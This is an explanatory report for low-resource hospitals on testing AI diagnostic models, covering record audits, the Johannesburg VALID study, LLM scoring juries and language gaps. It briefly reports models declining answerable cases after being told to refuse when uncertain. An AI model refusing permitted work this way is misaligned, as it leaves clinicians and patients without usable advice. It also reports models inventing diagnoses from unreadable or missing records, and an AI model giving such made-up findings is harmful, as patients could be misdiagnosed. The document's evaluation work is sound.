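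A 78-year-old with high blood pressure already reaches the threshold of 2 points, so the answer is the same even if the record doesn't show whether they have diabetes. A 60-year-old whose only known risk factor is high blood pressure has 1 point without diabetes and 2 with it, so the correct answer is "unable to determine". In general, the answer is undetermined when the lowest possible score is below the threshold and the highest possible score reaches it.

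Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, which answered at least 93% of cases correctly when given complete information. When a missing item could change the answer, the models correctly declined to answer in only 11% to 64% of cases. When they were made to write out their reasoning, 82% of their errors came from assuming a plausible value for the missing item.

The newest models in these tests date from early 2026, and later models may more often request missing information instead of guessing. A hospital can test a newer model by deleting the HIV status from some of its own test cases and checking whether the model flags the gap.

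### Auditing the hospital's own records

Two people who know the hospital's files could carry out a useful audit in a week or two. The scoring method of Mlonyeni and colleagues is a good starting point, with some changes for a diagnostic tool:

1. List 10 to 12 items that matter for the chosen task. For adults at the first ward round, these might be age, sex, main complaint and its duration, vital signs, examination findings, past illnesses, current medicines, HIV status, pregnancy status and recent test results.
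2. Draw 100 recent admissions at random from the admissions register, not from the shelves, so that lost files are part of the sample.
3. Mark each item as present or missing at the time when the tool would run. A result that arrived on day four doesn't count if the tool runs on day two. Count illegible entries and lost files as missing, and skip items that don't apply, such as pregnancy in men.
4. Have both people score the same ten files separately, compare their answers and settle any unclear definitions before they continue.
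5. For a sample of the missing items, find the cause by looking in the laboratory register and the HIV clinic's system.
6. Visit 20 current inpatients, with their permission, and compare the file with what they say and with the original test results. This step finds wrong entries, and facts that patients gave but nobody wrote down.

If 40 of the 100 files lack an item, the true share is probably between about 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to plan repairs. The causes in steps 5 and 6 matter more than the total. If most missing HIV results are in the clinic's system, the hospital needs a way to look them up, and more training in history-taking would help little.

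### When the tool should ask or decline

A hospital can also use the audit to set a minimum record, the items that must be present before the tool gives a diagnosis. The list has to be short because, if each item is missing from 10% of files independently of the others, 65% of files will fail a check of ten items, compared with 34% for four items. Penda had to relax its red alerts for a similar reason.

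The rule from the stroke score is a good way to choose the items. An item belongs in the minimum record if a plausible answer could change what the team does next. For the invented hospital, the list might look like this:

| Item | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Age, main complaint and duration | Give no diagnosis until someone enters them |
| Temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level | Ask for them; if they remain unavailable, decline and advise a clinician to examine the patient now |
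| HIV status | Ask; if it is unknown, recommend a test and give separate answers for "positive" and "negative" |
| Pregnancy status, where relevant | Ask; if it is unknown, recommend a test and keep the complications of pregnancy on the list |

Staff need to be able to enter "unknown" as well as yes or no. An unconscious patient can't give a history, and if staff can't continue past the form without one, they will invent answers. Entering "unknown" also records, as information for the model, that someone tried to find out. In the earlier example, giving separate answers for each HIV status means the clinician sees 40% and 10% instead of the misleading 19%, and can see why a test is needed.

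Ordinary software should check for these items before anything goes to the model, since it can reliably detect an empty field, even though it can't judge the quality of a history. Watanabe and colleagues instead told the models to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain. Correct refusals rose to between 43% and 86%, but some models also began to refuse when they had enough information. Llama 4 Maverick declined correctly most often, but its accuracy on incomplete cases that it could have settled fell from 81% to 62%. Asking the models to check their own answers did not solve the problem either.

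### Getting paper notes into the computer

Improving paper records is a sensible first step, because bad handwriting is hard to read for both a clerk and a model working from a photo. *From History to Plan* describes a project at Wallaga University Hospital in Ethiopia that combined staff training, standard forms and regular feedback. The share of records with fully clear initial notes rose from 3.3% to 70%, and the share with legible numbers, such as dates, rose from 8.3% to 82.8%. These gains may fade once the feedback stops, so the hospital should repeat its audit.

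Typing data by hand needs the least new technology and can put each fact in the right field. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes, and delays in entering data can make advice useless. In Homa Bay, nurses were the largest group entering data, and staff sometimes entered it after the visit. Chepkirui and colleagues did not measure typing errors, although one county official told them that accuracy was "still an issue".

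Photographing notes is quicker and preserves the original for checking. In Homa Bay, 27 of the 112 facilities used ScanForm, an AI tool that turns handwritten registers into data. Chepkirui and colleagues say it improved accuracy but give no error rate. Registers have fixed columns, so they are easier to read than a ward note with arrows and crossings-out. A misread decimal point can turn a potassium level of 5.6 into 56, so the software should reject impossible values and show the clinician the photograph beside the extracted text.

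Of these methods, only dictation has a published error rate in the sources on LMIC hospitals discussed here. PATH describes a project in eight Nigerian tertiary hospitals, where 34 clinicians dictated more than 6,400 notes. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, was below 8% in controlled conditions and below 15% in live use. At 15%, a 200-word note would contain 30 errors. Documentation time fell from 8.3 to 3.2 minutes per patient, which would save about eight and a half hours of work per 100 patients. The figures come from Intron Health, which supplied the software, and the software's accuracy varied in noisy wards.

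The word error rate doesn't show which errors are dangerous. Dropping "no" from "no fever" reverses a finding but counts the same as dropping "the". In an example from PATH, a health worker using SMARThealth GPT, the Indian pregnancy chatbot, asked in Telugu about vomiting (*vanthulu*). The speech software transcribed the word as *panthulu*, and the chatbot replied about vaginal discharge.

For many hospitals, the most practical approach is to type the few items in the minimum record and photograph or dictate the rest. To compare methods, staff could process the same 30 notes with each one and check ten critical details per note, such as drug names, doses, test values and the word "no", for a total of 300 details per method. If all 300 are correct, the method's true error rate on such details is probably below about 1%. If 15 are wrong, or 5%, a clinician should confirm details of this kind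 before the model uses them.

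## Testing models on the hospital's own cases

Once a hospital can digitise its notes, it can run several models on past admissions and compare their answers with specialists' opinions. This takes a lot of the specialists' time, and a supplier may offer a model's exam score instead.

### What exams and written cases leave out

Exam scores depend heavily on the format of the questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed the answer choices from medical exam questions, and the models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two largest drops came from models specialised for medicine. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) restructured questions to make guessing harder, and the best model's score fell by 31 percentage points in Polish and 28 in English. They found little evidence that models had memorised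 the questions, so the original format had probably inflated the scores.

A model can also know a guideline but fail to apply it to a patient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a Chinese-language test of ten models, which scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on guideline knowledge but only 0.18 to 0.45 on real laboratory cases. On those cases, the models usually identified the relevant facts but failed to match them to the right evidence or recommendation. The models' ranking also changed between levels of the test, so the model that scores highest on a knowledge exam may not be the best one for a hospital's patients.

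Vignettes, which are written patient cases, are closer to practice. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, gave them to 21 models. When the models had all the relevant information, each named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. However, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential, which is what a team on its first ward round needs most.

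Scoring can also be too generous. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of difficult published cases, which typically run to about 1,080 words. The correct diagnosis was among the model's ten suggestions in 42% of cases (its "top-10 accuracy"), but ranked first in only 12%. The cases were too recent for the model to have memorised them, and the researchers suspect that top-10 scoring rewards good guesses. Hospitals should therefore give it little weight.

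Tests on real patients' records reveal differences between models that score similarly in exams. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 written questions that US physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the advice contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The models also did worse when physicians changed details that should have made no difference. The patients were American and had access to the medical tests available in the US, so a hospital elsewhere can't assume that the models would rank the same way on its own cases.

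### How the Johannesburg test worked

The most useful example for a public hospital is the VALID study at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical officers assembled the records of 539 inpatients, about 80% of them from internal medicine and the rest from paediatrics. A third of the patients had neurological illnesses and a quarter had respiratory ones. The records contained clinical notes, vital signs, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports.

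Pairs of specialists then reviewed 300 of these cases to provide the reference standard. Each specialist read the file alone, and the two met to agree on a diagnosis, a differential at admission and the reasoning behind them. They looked at the ward diagnosis and scored an answer from one randomly chosen model only after they had agreed. A hospital should follow the same order, because seeing a model's answer first may influence the specialists' own diagnosis.

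Ten models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received the same files and instructions. They could not search the web, and each gave one answer per case. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage because it ran at its highest reasoning setting while the others ran at their defaults.

The researchers also scored the ward diagnoses against the specialists' answers. A hospital needs this comparison to judge whether a model could improve on the care patients now get. Scoring the model alone would show only how far it falls short of two specialists with time to study the file.

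Each answer received up to four scores from 1 to 5, for the diagnosis, the differential, the clinical reasoning and patient safety. The safety score estimates what would happen if the team treated the patient based on the tested answer but the specialists' answer was correct. A 1 means that critical harm, such as death or severe permanent injury, is likely, and a 2 means that major harm is probable.

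Ward notes did not explain the doctors' reasoning, so the comparison with the wards uses a composite called S3, which leaves reasoning out:

S3 = 0.4 × diagnosis + 0.2 × differential + 0.4 × safety

- GPT-5.1: 0.4 × 3.36 + 0.2 × 3.04 + 0.4 × 3.50 = 3.35
- Wards: 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.2 × 1.99 + 0.4 × 2.54 = 2.50

The differential accounts for 0.21 of the 0.85-point gap, or about a quarter. Scoring the differential is probably unfair to the wards, since their notes often contained no structured differential, and a busy doctor may consider a condition without writing it down. Without it, and with the other two scores weighted equally, GPT-5.1 gets 3.43 and the wards 2.63. The gap is still 0.80, so unwritten differentials don't explain the result.

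### Using language models to score the answers

Scoring ten models on 300 cases, with four scores per case, required more than 10,000 judgements, too many for the specialists to make. The researchers therefore gave most of the scoring to three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and averaged their scores. All three were also among the ten models being tested.

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) compares this "jury" with 330 scores from the specialists. The jury's scores were about one point lower, so the researchers calibrated them using isotonic regression. This method converts each jury score into roughly the score that specialists gave to similar answers, without letting a higher jury score become a lower calibrated one. Calibration raised GPT-5.1's score to 4.01 and the wards' score to 3.57. The order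 stayed the same, but the gap fell by about half, to 0.44, partly because no score can rise above 5. Only 30 of the 330 specialist scores were for ward diagnoses, so the calibration is less certain for the wards than for the models.

The jury ranked answers in much the same order as the specialists, with a correlation of 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.52 for safety, where 1 means an identical order. When other specialists re-scored 30 of the answers, their correlations with the original scores were only 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.29 for safety. With so few cases, the true value behind the 0.40 could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.67. It is reasonable to conclude that the jury agreed with the specialists about as well as a second group of specialists would, but not that it agreed better.

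The jury did not favour its own members' answers or those of other models from the same companies. It also made few severe mistakes. It rated 4.2% of the answers that the specialists considered potentially harmful at least three points safer than they did. But when one juror made such a mistake, the others often did too, so three models offer less protection than three independent opinions. In one of these disagreements, the specialists were wrong because they had overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis in the answer. In another, they were worried about stroke management in a young patient, but the jury did not have the patient's age.

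Bassett and colleagues write that the jury did not see the specialists' reasoning, but Rouillard and colleagues write that it did. A hospital that copies the method and wants to score reasoning should give the jury the specialists' reasoning.

Other studies give reasons for caution. Rouillard and colleagues cite research from Rwanda in which even the best models matched expert scoring on only 4 of 11 criteria, and did worse when the text was in Kinyarwanda. Buckley and colleagues found that, on one set of cases and with the same scoring rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians' scores 68% of the time, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 only about 30%. They then raised a smaller open model's agreement from 46% to 61% by training it on 93 answers that physicians had scored. That model can run on a single 80 GB graphics processor inside a hospital, so patients' records need not leave the building.

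LLM scorers are particularly weak at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one added or removed fact, and found them better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted were omissions, so an LLM scorer could miss the most common kind. The VALID jury had the specialists' list of diagnoses to compare with, which should have helped it notice omissions. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an LLM scorer against physicians separately for each criterion, and a hospital should do this above all for the safety criterion.

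### Similar averages at very different prices

All ten models scored higher than the wards on average. Here are four of them, with costs rounded:

| | S3 | Cost per case | Low-scoring answers | Cases answered, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | $0.15 | 10% | 288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.22 | $0.50 | 11% | 298 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.19 | $0.02 | 10% | 287 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 2.93 | $0.01 | 16% | 288 |
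| Ward diagnoses | 2.50 | – | 22% | 300 |

The models' prices varied 50-fold, but the lowest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.1, still scored 2.87, within 15% of the best. GPT-5 Mini scored within 5% of GPT-5.1 and cost about two cents a case. Choosing Grok instead would save a hospital one more cent a case but produce about six more low-scoring answers per 100 patients.

GPT-5.1 had a higher S3 than the ward diagnosis in at least 79% of cases, and every model did so in at least 62%. These figures include even the smallest differences in score, so they don't mean that the wards were wrong in most cases. The specialists disagreed with the ward diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, but the researchers had chosen more than half of the 300 because the models and the ward disagreed, so this isn't the hospital's error rate.

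Bassett and colleagues estimate that their specialists cost about $40 per case, or as little as $2 at Nigerian public-sector salaries. In Medical Brief's *SA doctors beaten by AI in hospital study*, Bassett describes an "era of cheap, good-quality (AI) diagnosis". The AI's answers are cheap, but the cost per case excludes the work of assembling the record and checking the answer.

The two Claude models returned a diagnosis in only about 65% of cases, because Anthropic accepted at most 100 images per request and a CT or MRI scan can contain hundreds. The published scores ignore unanswered cases. To check whether this raised Claude's scores, the researchers compared all the models on the 195 cases they had all answered. The scores hardly changed, so the comparison is a fair measure of answer quality. But a hospital should count unanswered cases as failures, because the tool gives those patients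 no diagnosis.

### The worst answers

An average safety score can hide dangerous answers. A model that scores 4 on each of four patients has the same average as one that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, but the answer that scored 1 may seriously harm a patient. Tail risk is the share of answers bad enough to cause serious harm.

In VALID, 10% to 18% of answers scored below 2, depending on the model, compared with 65 of the 300 ward diagnoses (22%). The best models' rate was about half that of the wards, but the difference between the weakest model (18%) and the wards could be due to chance.

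It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the cut-off applies to the safety score in the paper's text but to S3 in the caption of the results table. An answer that scores 3 for diagnosis, 3 for the differential and 1 for safety has an S3 of 2.2, so a cut-off on S3 would miss it even though critical harm is likely. A ward diagnosis that scores 2, 1 and 2, in the same order, has an S3 of 1.8 and would count as low-scoring, partly because nobody wrote down a differential. If the researchers used S3, the wards' 22% may overstate how dangerous their diagnoses were.

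The percentages also depend on how strict the scorer is. With calibrated scores and a cut-off of 2.5, fewer than 3% of answers were low-scoring for the wards and for each model. Comparing models with wards is therefore more informative than any single rate, and a rate of 10% does not mean that one patient in ten would come to harm.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Some answers scored badly because the specialists had made a mistake. The researchers picked the 20 cases in which the models as a group differed most from the specialists, and asked the two most senior panels to diagnose them again. Against the senior panels' diagnoses, GPT-5.1 scored 3.29, the original specialists 2.57 and the wards 2.25. Nine of the ten models scored above the original specialists, but the probability of a real advantage was above 95% for only two of them.

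GPT-5.1 scored 3.29 on these cases, almost the same as its average over all 300, even though the models had seemed to do especially badly on them. Many of the original reference answers were therefore probably wrong. If specialists are wrong in 5 of every 100 cases and a model is right in all 5, the model's low-scoring rate could be 5 percentage points too high.

The result doesn't show that models generally diagnose better than specialists. The researchers chose cases with extreme disagreement, and they acknowledge that this makes the results only indicative. The senior panels could also see both earlier answers, so a well-written explanation from the models may have swayed them. Bassett and colleagues don't address this. In *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, an August 2026 rewrite, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) report that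 a combination of three models also beat the original specialists on these cases, but that comparison has the same weakness. Having senior specialists diagnose the cases without seeing either answer would be a stronger test.

### An accident with the radiology reports

While analysing those 20 cases, the researchers found that the models had received every radiology report as an image of 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. They reran all the cases with readable reports, and the main results come from that second run. The models received the scans themselves both times, so comparing the two runs provides an unplanned test of the effect of readable reports.

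For the seven models with published results from both runs, readable reports raised a composite score, which includes reasoning, by about 0.16 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, from 2.90 to 3.28, while Claude Opus 4.1 did not improve. So most of these models relied partly on a radiologist's written interpretation, and a hospital that takes X-rays but has nobody to report on them should expect somewhat worse results. In a few further trials with unreadable reports and no scans, models sometimes invented diagnoses.

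The models had produced plausible answers for whole files with unreadable pages, and nobody noticed until late in the study. Before trusting any score, a hospital should open the files exactly as the model receives them.

### Patients and records the study left out

VALID used real records, but they were not a typical sample of admissions. Every patient had laboratory results and at least one other investigation, such as an ECG or a scan. The researchers excluded cases that were too simple, that lacked a history or examination, or that lacked a test essential for the suspected condition. This ruled out patients with suspected pneumonia but no chest X-ray and patients with suspected stroke but no brain scan, both of whom are common in many district hospitals.

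*MAP* (2025) suggests how much incomplete records could affect accuracy. In tests on inpatient cases, adding radiology findings raised accuracy for digestive diseases from 47.5% to 78.5%, and adding a full medical history raised it for mental disorders from 23% to 80%. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers for 10% of patients with complete records and 20% of the rest. If 40% of a hospital's patients have incomplete records, the overall rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, but a test restricted to complete records would put it at 10%.

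The records were also easier to use than a ward file, because study staff typed up the notes, giving priority to those by senior doctors, and physicians proofread every case. Bassett and colleagues point out that staff did not tidy up the content and kept cases with no medication or social history. That reasonably answers concerns about content, but not about misread handwriting or a result filed under another patient's name.

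Another limitation is that the models received the assembled record of the admission, including test results that may have come back days after the patient arrived. The findings therefore apply more to using a model for a second opinion late in the stay than to using it for advice on the first ward round.

The researchers chose 161 cases because the models and wards disagreed, but this selection accounts for little of the models' lead. In the other 139 cases, which they chose mostly at random, GPT-5.1 scored 3.43 and the wards 2.63, a gap of 0.80, compared with 0.89 in the disputed cases.

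The study is good evidence that models can improve on written ward diagnoses at a large public hospital with CT, MRI and radiology reports. Bassett and colleagues list the use of a single hospital as a limitation and call for tests elsewhere, and their August rewrite also calls for studies on current patients. For a hospital with only basic tests, VALID's method is more useful to copy than its results are for predicting how well models would work there.

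### A test that a hospital could copy

The following version is smaller than VALID and includes the patients it left out.

1. **Decide what counts as failure.** Write down the task, who will use the answer and at what point in the stay. Agree on the result that would make the hospital reject the tool before anyone sees a score.
2. **Draw 150 recent admissions at random from the register.** Keep those with missing tests, poor notes or simple illnesses. Add about 20 cases of dangerous conditions that the tool must not miss, such as meningitis, and report their results separately.
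3. **Cut off each record at the moment when the tool would run.** As in the audit of records, leave out anything that arrived later. Remove names and other identifying details too.
4. **Use 30 of the 150 cases to adjust the instructions, then leave them out of the results.** The VALID researchers tried six versions of their instructions while collecting data. Without separate cases, good scores may partly reflect instructions that happen to suit the test.
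5. **Ask two specialists to agree on the reference answers.** They should work separately first, without seeing the ward's or the models' answers. Let them use later results and the patient's response to treatment, which the models can't see. Where the diagnosis is still uncertain, they should record that, along with the conditions that a good answer would list.
6. **Run at least two models, one of them cheap.** Use the scanning, typing or dictation method that the hospital plans to use in practice, and open ten files as the model receives them. Record the exact version, date, settings and cost. Bassett and colleagues date all their runs to October 2025 but list a GPT-5.1 version from 13 November, and a mismatch like that makes a test harder to repeat. Count a missing answer as a failure.
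7. **Score the answers without labels.** Put ward diagnoses and model answers into the same plain format, so that clinicians can't easily tell them apart, and score diagnosis and safety separately. If there are too many, an LLM can sort them first, but clinicians should read every answer it marks as unsafe and a random sample of at least 50 others.
8. **Read every answer that scores 1 or 2 for safety.** Note whether the model left something out, chose the wrong diagnosis or invented a finding. Report complete and incomplete records separately.

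A hospital with no specialists could ask a teaching hospital to provide the reference answers remotely. For 150 cases, this would cost $6,000 at VALID's figure of $40 per case, or $300 at the lower Nigerian estimate of $2. Running three models on those cases, at 50 cents per case for each model, would add $225.

The remaining 120 random cases are enough to reject a poor model but not to prove that a good one is safe. If 12 answers are unsafe, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. If none are unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or one patient in 40. Results for incomplete records will be less precise, since 4 unsafe answers out of 40 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 23%.

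The hospital should keep the cases private, so that they don't end up in a model's training data, and reuse them when models change. Newer models have replaced most of those in VALID. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most knowledge work, and it also offers the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's leading model is Gemini 4. These newer models will probably do better than their predecessors, but VALID tested none of them. Once the hospital has the reference answers, running a new model on the 120 cases would cost about $60, at 50 cents each, and clinicians would need time to score its answers.

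## Fitting the tool to local languages, diseases and guidelines

A model that does badly on the hospital's own cases may still be usable if the hospital can fix the cause. The model's training text is mostly in English and from rich countries, while the hospital's patients may speak another language and have a different mix of diseases, and its treatment guidelines may differ.

### Three mismatches

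In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same 12 questions in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question describes a child with malaria who can't drink, a danger sign that calls for urgent referral. When the emergency questions were in Hausa, small models often replied with unintelligible or evasive text.

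Disease frequency matters because the same symptoms point to different illnesses in different places. Suppose a pattern of fever and chills is four times as common in feverish patients with malaria as in those without it. Where 1% of feverish patients have malaria, the pattern raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. Where 40% have it, the odds rise from 40:60 to 160:60, or about 73%. A model that uses the 1% rate where the true rate is 40% will rank malaria too low. A model that attributes every fever to malaria is also dangerous, because it will miss meningitis.

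A model can make the right diagnosis and still recommend a treatment that local guidelines prohibit. Nigeria's guidelines prohibit chloroquine for falciparum malaria, the most dangerous kind, and recommend artemisinin-based combinations instead. Chloroquine still works against malaria in some other parts of the world, so older and foreign texts recommend it. A list of available drugs would not prevent this mistake if the pharmacy still had chloroquine in stock.

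### Questions from community health workers in Rwanda

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers in four districts recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, for example because they were inaudible or lacked essential details. Linguists then corrected the transcripts and English translations of the remaining 5,609.

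Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote answers. So did five models: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open model specialised for medicine. Six senior doctors rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions, and the researchers dropped 18 on which the raters could not agree. Rutunda and colleagues used 11 scales, each from 1 to 5:

- **Content:** agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, accuracy of knowledge, logical reasoning, irrelevant content and omissions
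- **Safety:** severity of possible harm and likelihood of harm
- **Fit:** clarity, understanding of the local context and demographic bias

In English, Gemini 2 averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. Every model scored higher than the clinicians on every scale, and Gemini 2 averaged 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. The clinicians wrote shorter answers and lost many points for omissions, on which general practitioners scored 3.38 and nurses 3.28.

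Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The other four models lost an average of 0.15 points and still scored above the clinicians. The raters judged different questions in the two languages, so part of that loss could come from differences in question difficulty. The models also received transcripts that linguists had corrected, so the result doesn't include speech recognition errors.

The study shows that models can write better answers than clinicians, but not that they diagnose patients better. The raters had only the written question, with no test results or follow-up to show what the patient had. If a child had meningitis but the question suggested malaria, a clear and sensible answer about malaria could score 5. The nurses had also removed questions that lacked important information, whereas a clinician with a real patient has to notice what is missing, ask about it and examine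 the patient. Even when a model's advice is good, a health worker may not follow it.

Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, describe a follow-up study designed to fill some of these gaps. It records 800 real consultations in two Rwandan districts, translates the transcripts into English and asks a model for a referral decision and five possible diagnoses. Panels of general practitioners judge the referral decisions twice, first from the transcript and then knowing how the patient fared over the next 5 or 14 days. The health workers don't see the model's advice, so the study can't show whether it benefits patients. The study also excludes emergencies, which are a large part of a hospital's work.

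### Kenyan vignettes and African exam questions

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for models in Kenya, using 507 cases by nurses from three counties. Fifty-one doctors wrote answers by hand, and six family physicians compared them with answers from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3, again on 11 scales. The doctors scored 2.86 for agreement with guidelines and 2.58 for avoiding omissions, while the models scored 4.25 to 4.72 and 4.16 to 4.68, respectively.

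The comparison favoured the models in several ways. The doctors answered as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, while the models were instructed to act as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, against 377 to 1,015 words for the models, which gave the models more room to cover every point. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Agreement between the raters was also poor, with kappa scores from −0.10 to 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

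The doctors were typical of those who supervise nurses in Kenya's public primary care, so the results are more relevant to public services than results from a private clinic would be. But each case was a single written question in English, and few resembled a long admission with changing test results.

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate local medical knowledge from language, because its questions come from Africa but are in English. It collected 15,275 questions from 621 contributors in 16 countries and tested 30 models. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 79% on the experts' multiple-choice questions, about 9 points lower than on US exam questions. The gap was about 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 16 for the small Gemma-2B.

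The African questions may have been harder, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to missing local knowledge. Surprisingly, models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't. Trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned African places, and Olatunji and colleagues suggest that these may have been easier. The scores date from 2024, and all the models tested are now old.

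### The language gap in 2026

PATH reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. That figure is now out of date for the strongest models in some languages.

The best recent comparison is *HealMed* (2026), published in August. Its researchers translated 1,000 medical test items from English into eight languages, and two medical experts checked each translation. These are average scores on its four sets of multiple-choice questions, in per cent:

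| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 89 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 76 | 76 | 58 | 48 |
| MedGemma-27B (open, medical) | 80 | 70 | 59 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 75 | 71 | 39 | 16 |

The three commercial models lost at most 5 points in Swahili and between 5 and 12 in Zulu. The open models lost 18 to 36 points in Swahili and more in Zulu. Each score comes from about 300 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. *HealMed* includes no South Asian languages, so it can't update that part of PATH's figure. Newer models may do better than the ones it tested.

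Written answers showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 out of 5 in the six languages with the most digital text and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. But across all ten models in this part of the test, half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms. An LLM scored the answers, and experts checked its scores only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Its scores agreed well with the experts' in Thai but poorly in Japanese, so the Swahili and Zulu scores are uncertain.

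The choice of model therefore matters more than the language alone. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers should be especially careful. In the twelve-question Hausa test by Gabriel and colleagues, a correct answer scored 2, a wrong or unintelligible one 0 and a harmful one −1. Five small models averaged 1.57 in English but −0.03 in Hausa, while a leading commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. By the final count, a quarter of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. One small model sometimes answered in Swahili. Twelve questions are too few to rank individual models, but the difference between the small models and the commercial one is large.

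The gap affects some tools much more than others. Clinicians in Kenya learn and write their notes in English, according to Mwaniki and colleagues. A tool that acts as a second reader of English ward notes may therefore lose little accuracy, while a chatbot that questions patients in Swahili or Hausa depends on how well the model handles that language.

### Accents and mixed languages

Transcribing speech adds errors before the model receives any text. Clinicians and patients often switch languages within a sentence, as in PATH's example "blood pressure low hai", where "hai" is Hindi for "is". Transcription software that expects one language can get words in both languages wrong.

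*AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five speech recognition systems on 61 hours of everyday conversation that mixed English with 16 African languages and varieties. The best system had an average word error rate of 35.93%, and no system got below 24% in any language. By comparison, the Nigerian hospital dictation project had a rate below 15% in live use.

The difference is plausible, because a clinician dictating a note speaks alone and mostly in one language. But both figures come from Intron Health, the supplier in the Nigerian project, and they cover different speakers and recordings. Neither covers bedside conversations between clinicians and patients. A hospital that wants to record such conversations should first check that the tool transcribes critical details correctly, as it would for dictated notes. Until then, it would be safer for the clinician to dictate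 a summary and check it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Guidelines in the prompt.** The simplest remedy is to add a short summary of national guidelines to the model's fixed instructions, along with facts about local diseases, such as the current share of positive malaria tests. Penda did this with Kenyan guidelines, and in Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, 99% of the model's advice agreed with them. The review did not compare this with advice given without the summary, so we don't know how much the summary helped.

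A Nigerian test also leaves unclear whether local guidelines improve a model's accuracy. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented cases of fever and attributed the best model's 67.5% accuracy to embedded guidelines. But every model received the same prompt, which named the guidelines without including their text. No model sent an emergency patient home, but a program that always answered "refer now" would also have avoided that error, and it would have scored 50% for accuracy because half of the cases were emergencies. Two models scored lower, at 43% and 39%, even though they followed the required format.

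**Retrieval from national guidelines.** A full set of guidelines may be too long to send with every request. With retrieval-augmented generation, software divides the guidelines into passages, finds those that best match the patient's details and adds them to the prompt. The clinician can then check the advice against those passages.

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built such a system for guidelines from NICE, which sets clinical guidance in England. *MDIA* (2026) cites a 67% reduction in unsafe responses for a NICE system, and 99.5% "faithfulness", a measure of whether answers keep to the retrieved text. The evidence from LMICs is more limited. *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* tested retrieval from Colombian guidelines with only ten questions, and a physician judged the best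 model 90% accurate. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, used retrieval to prepare test questions, and a hospital could do the same with its own guidelines.

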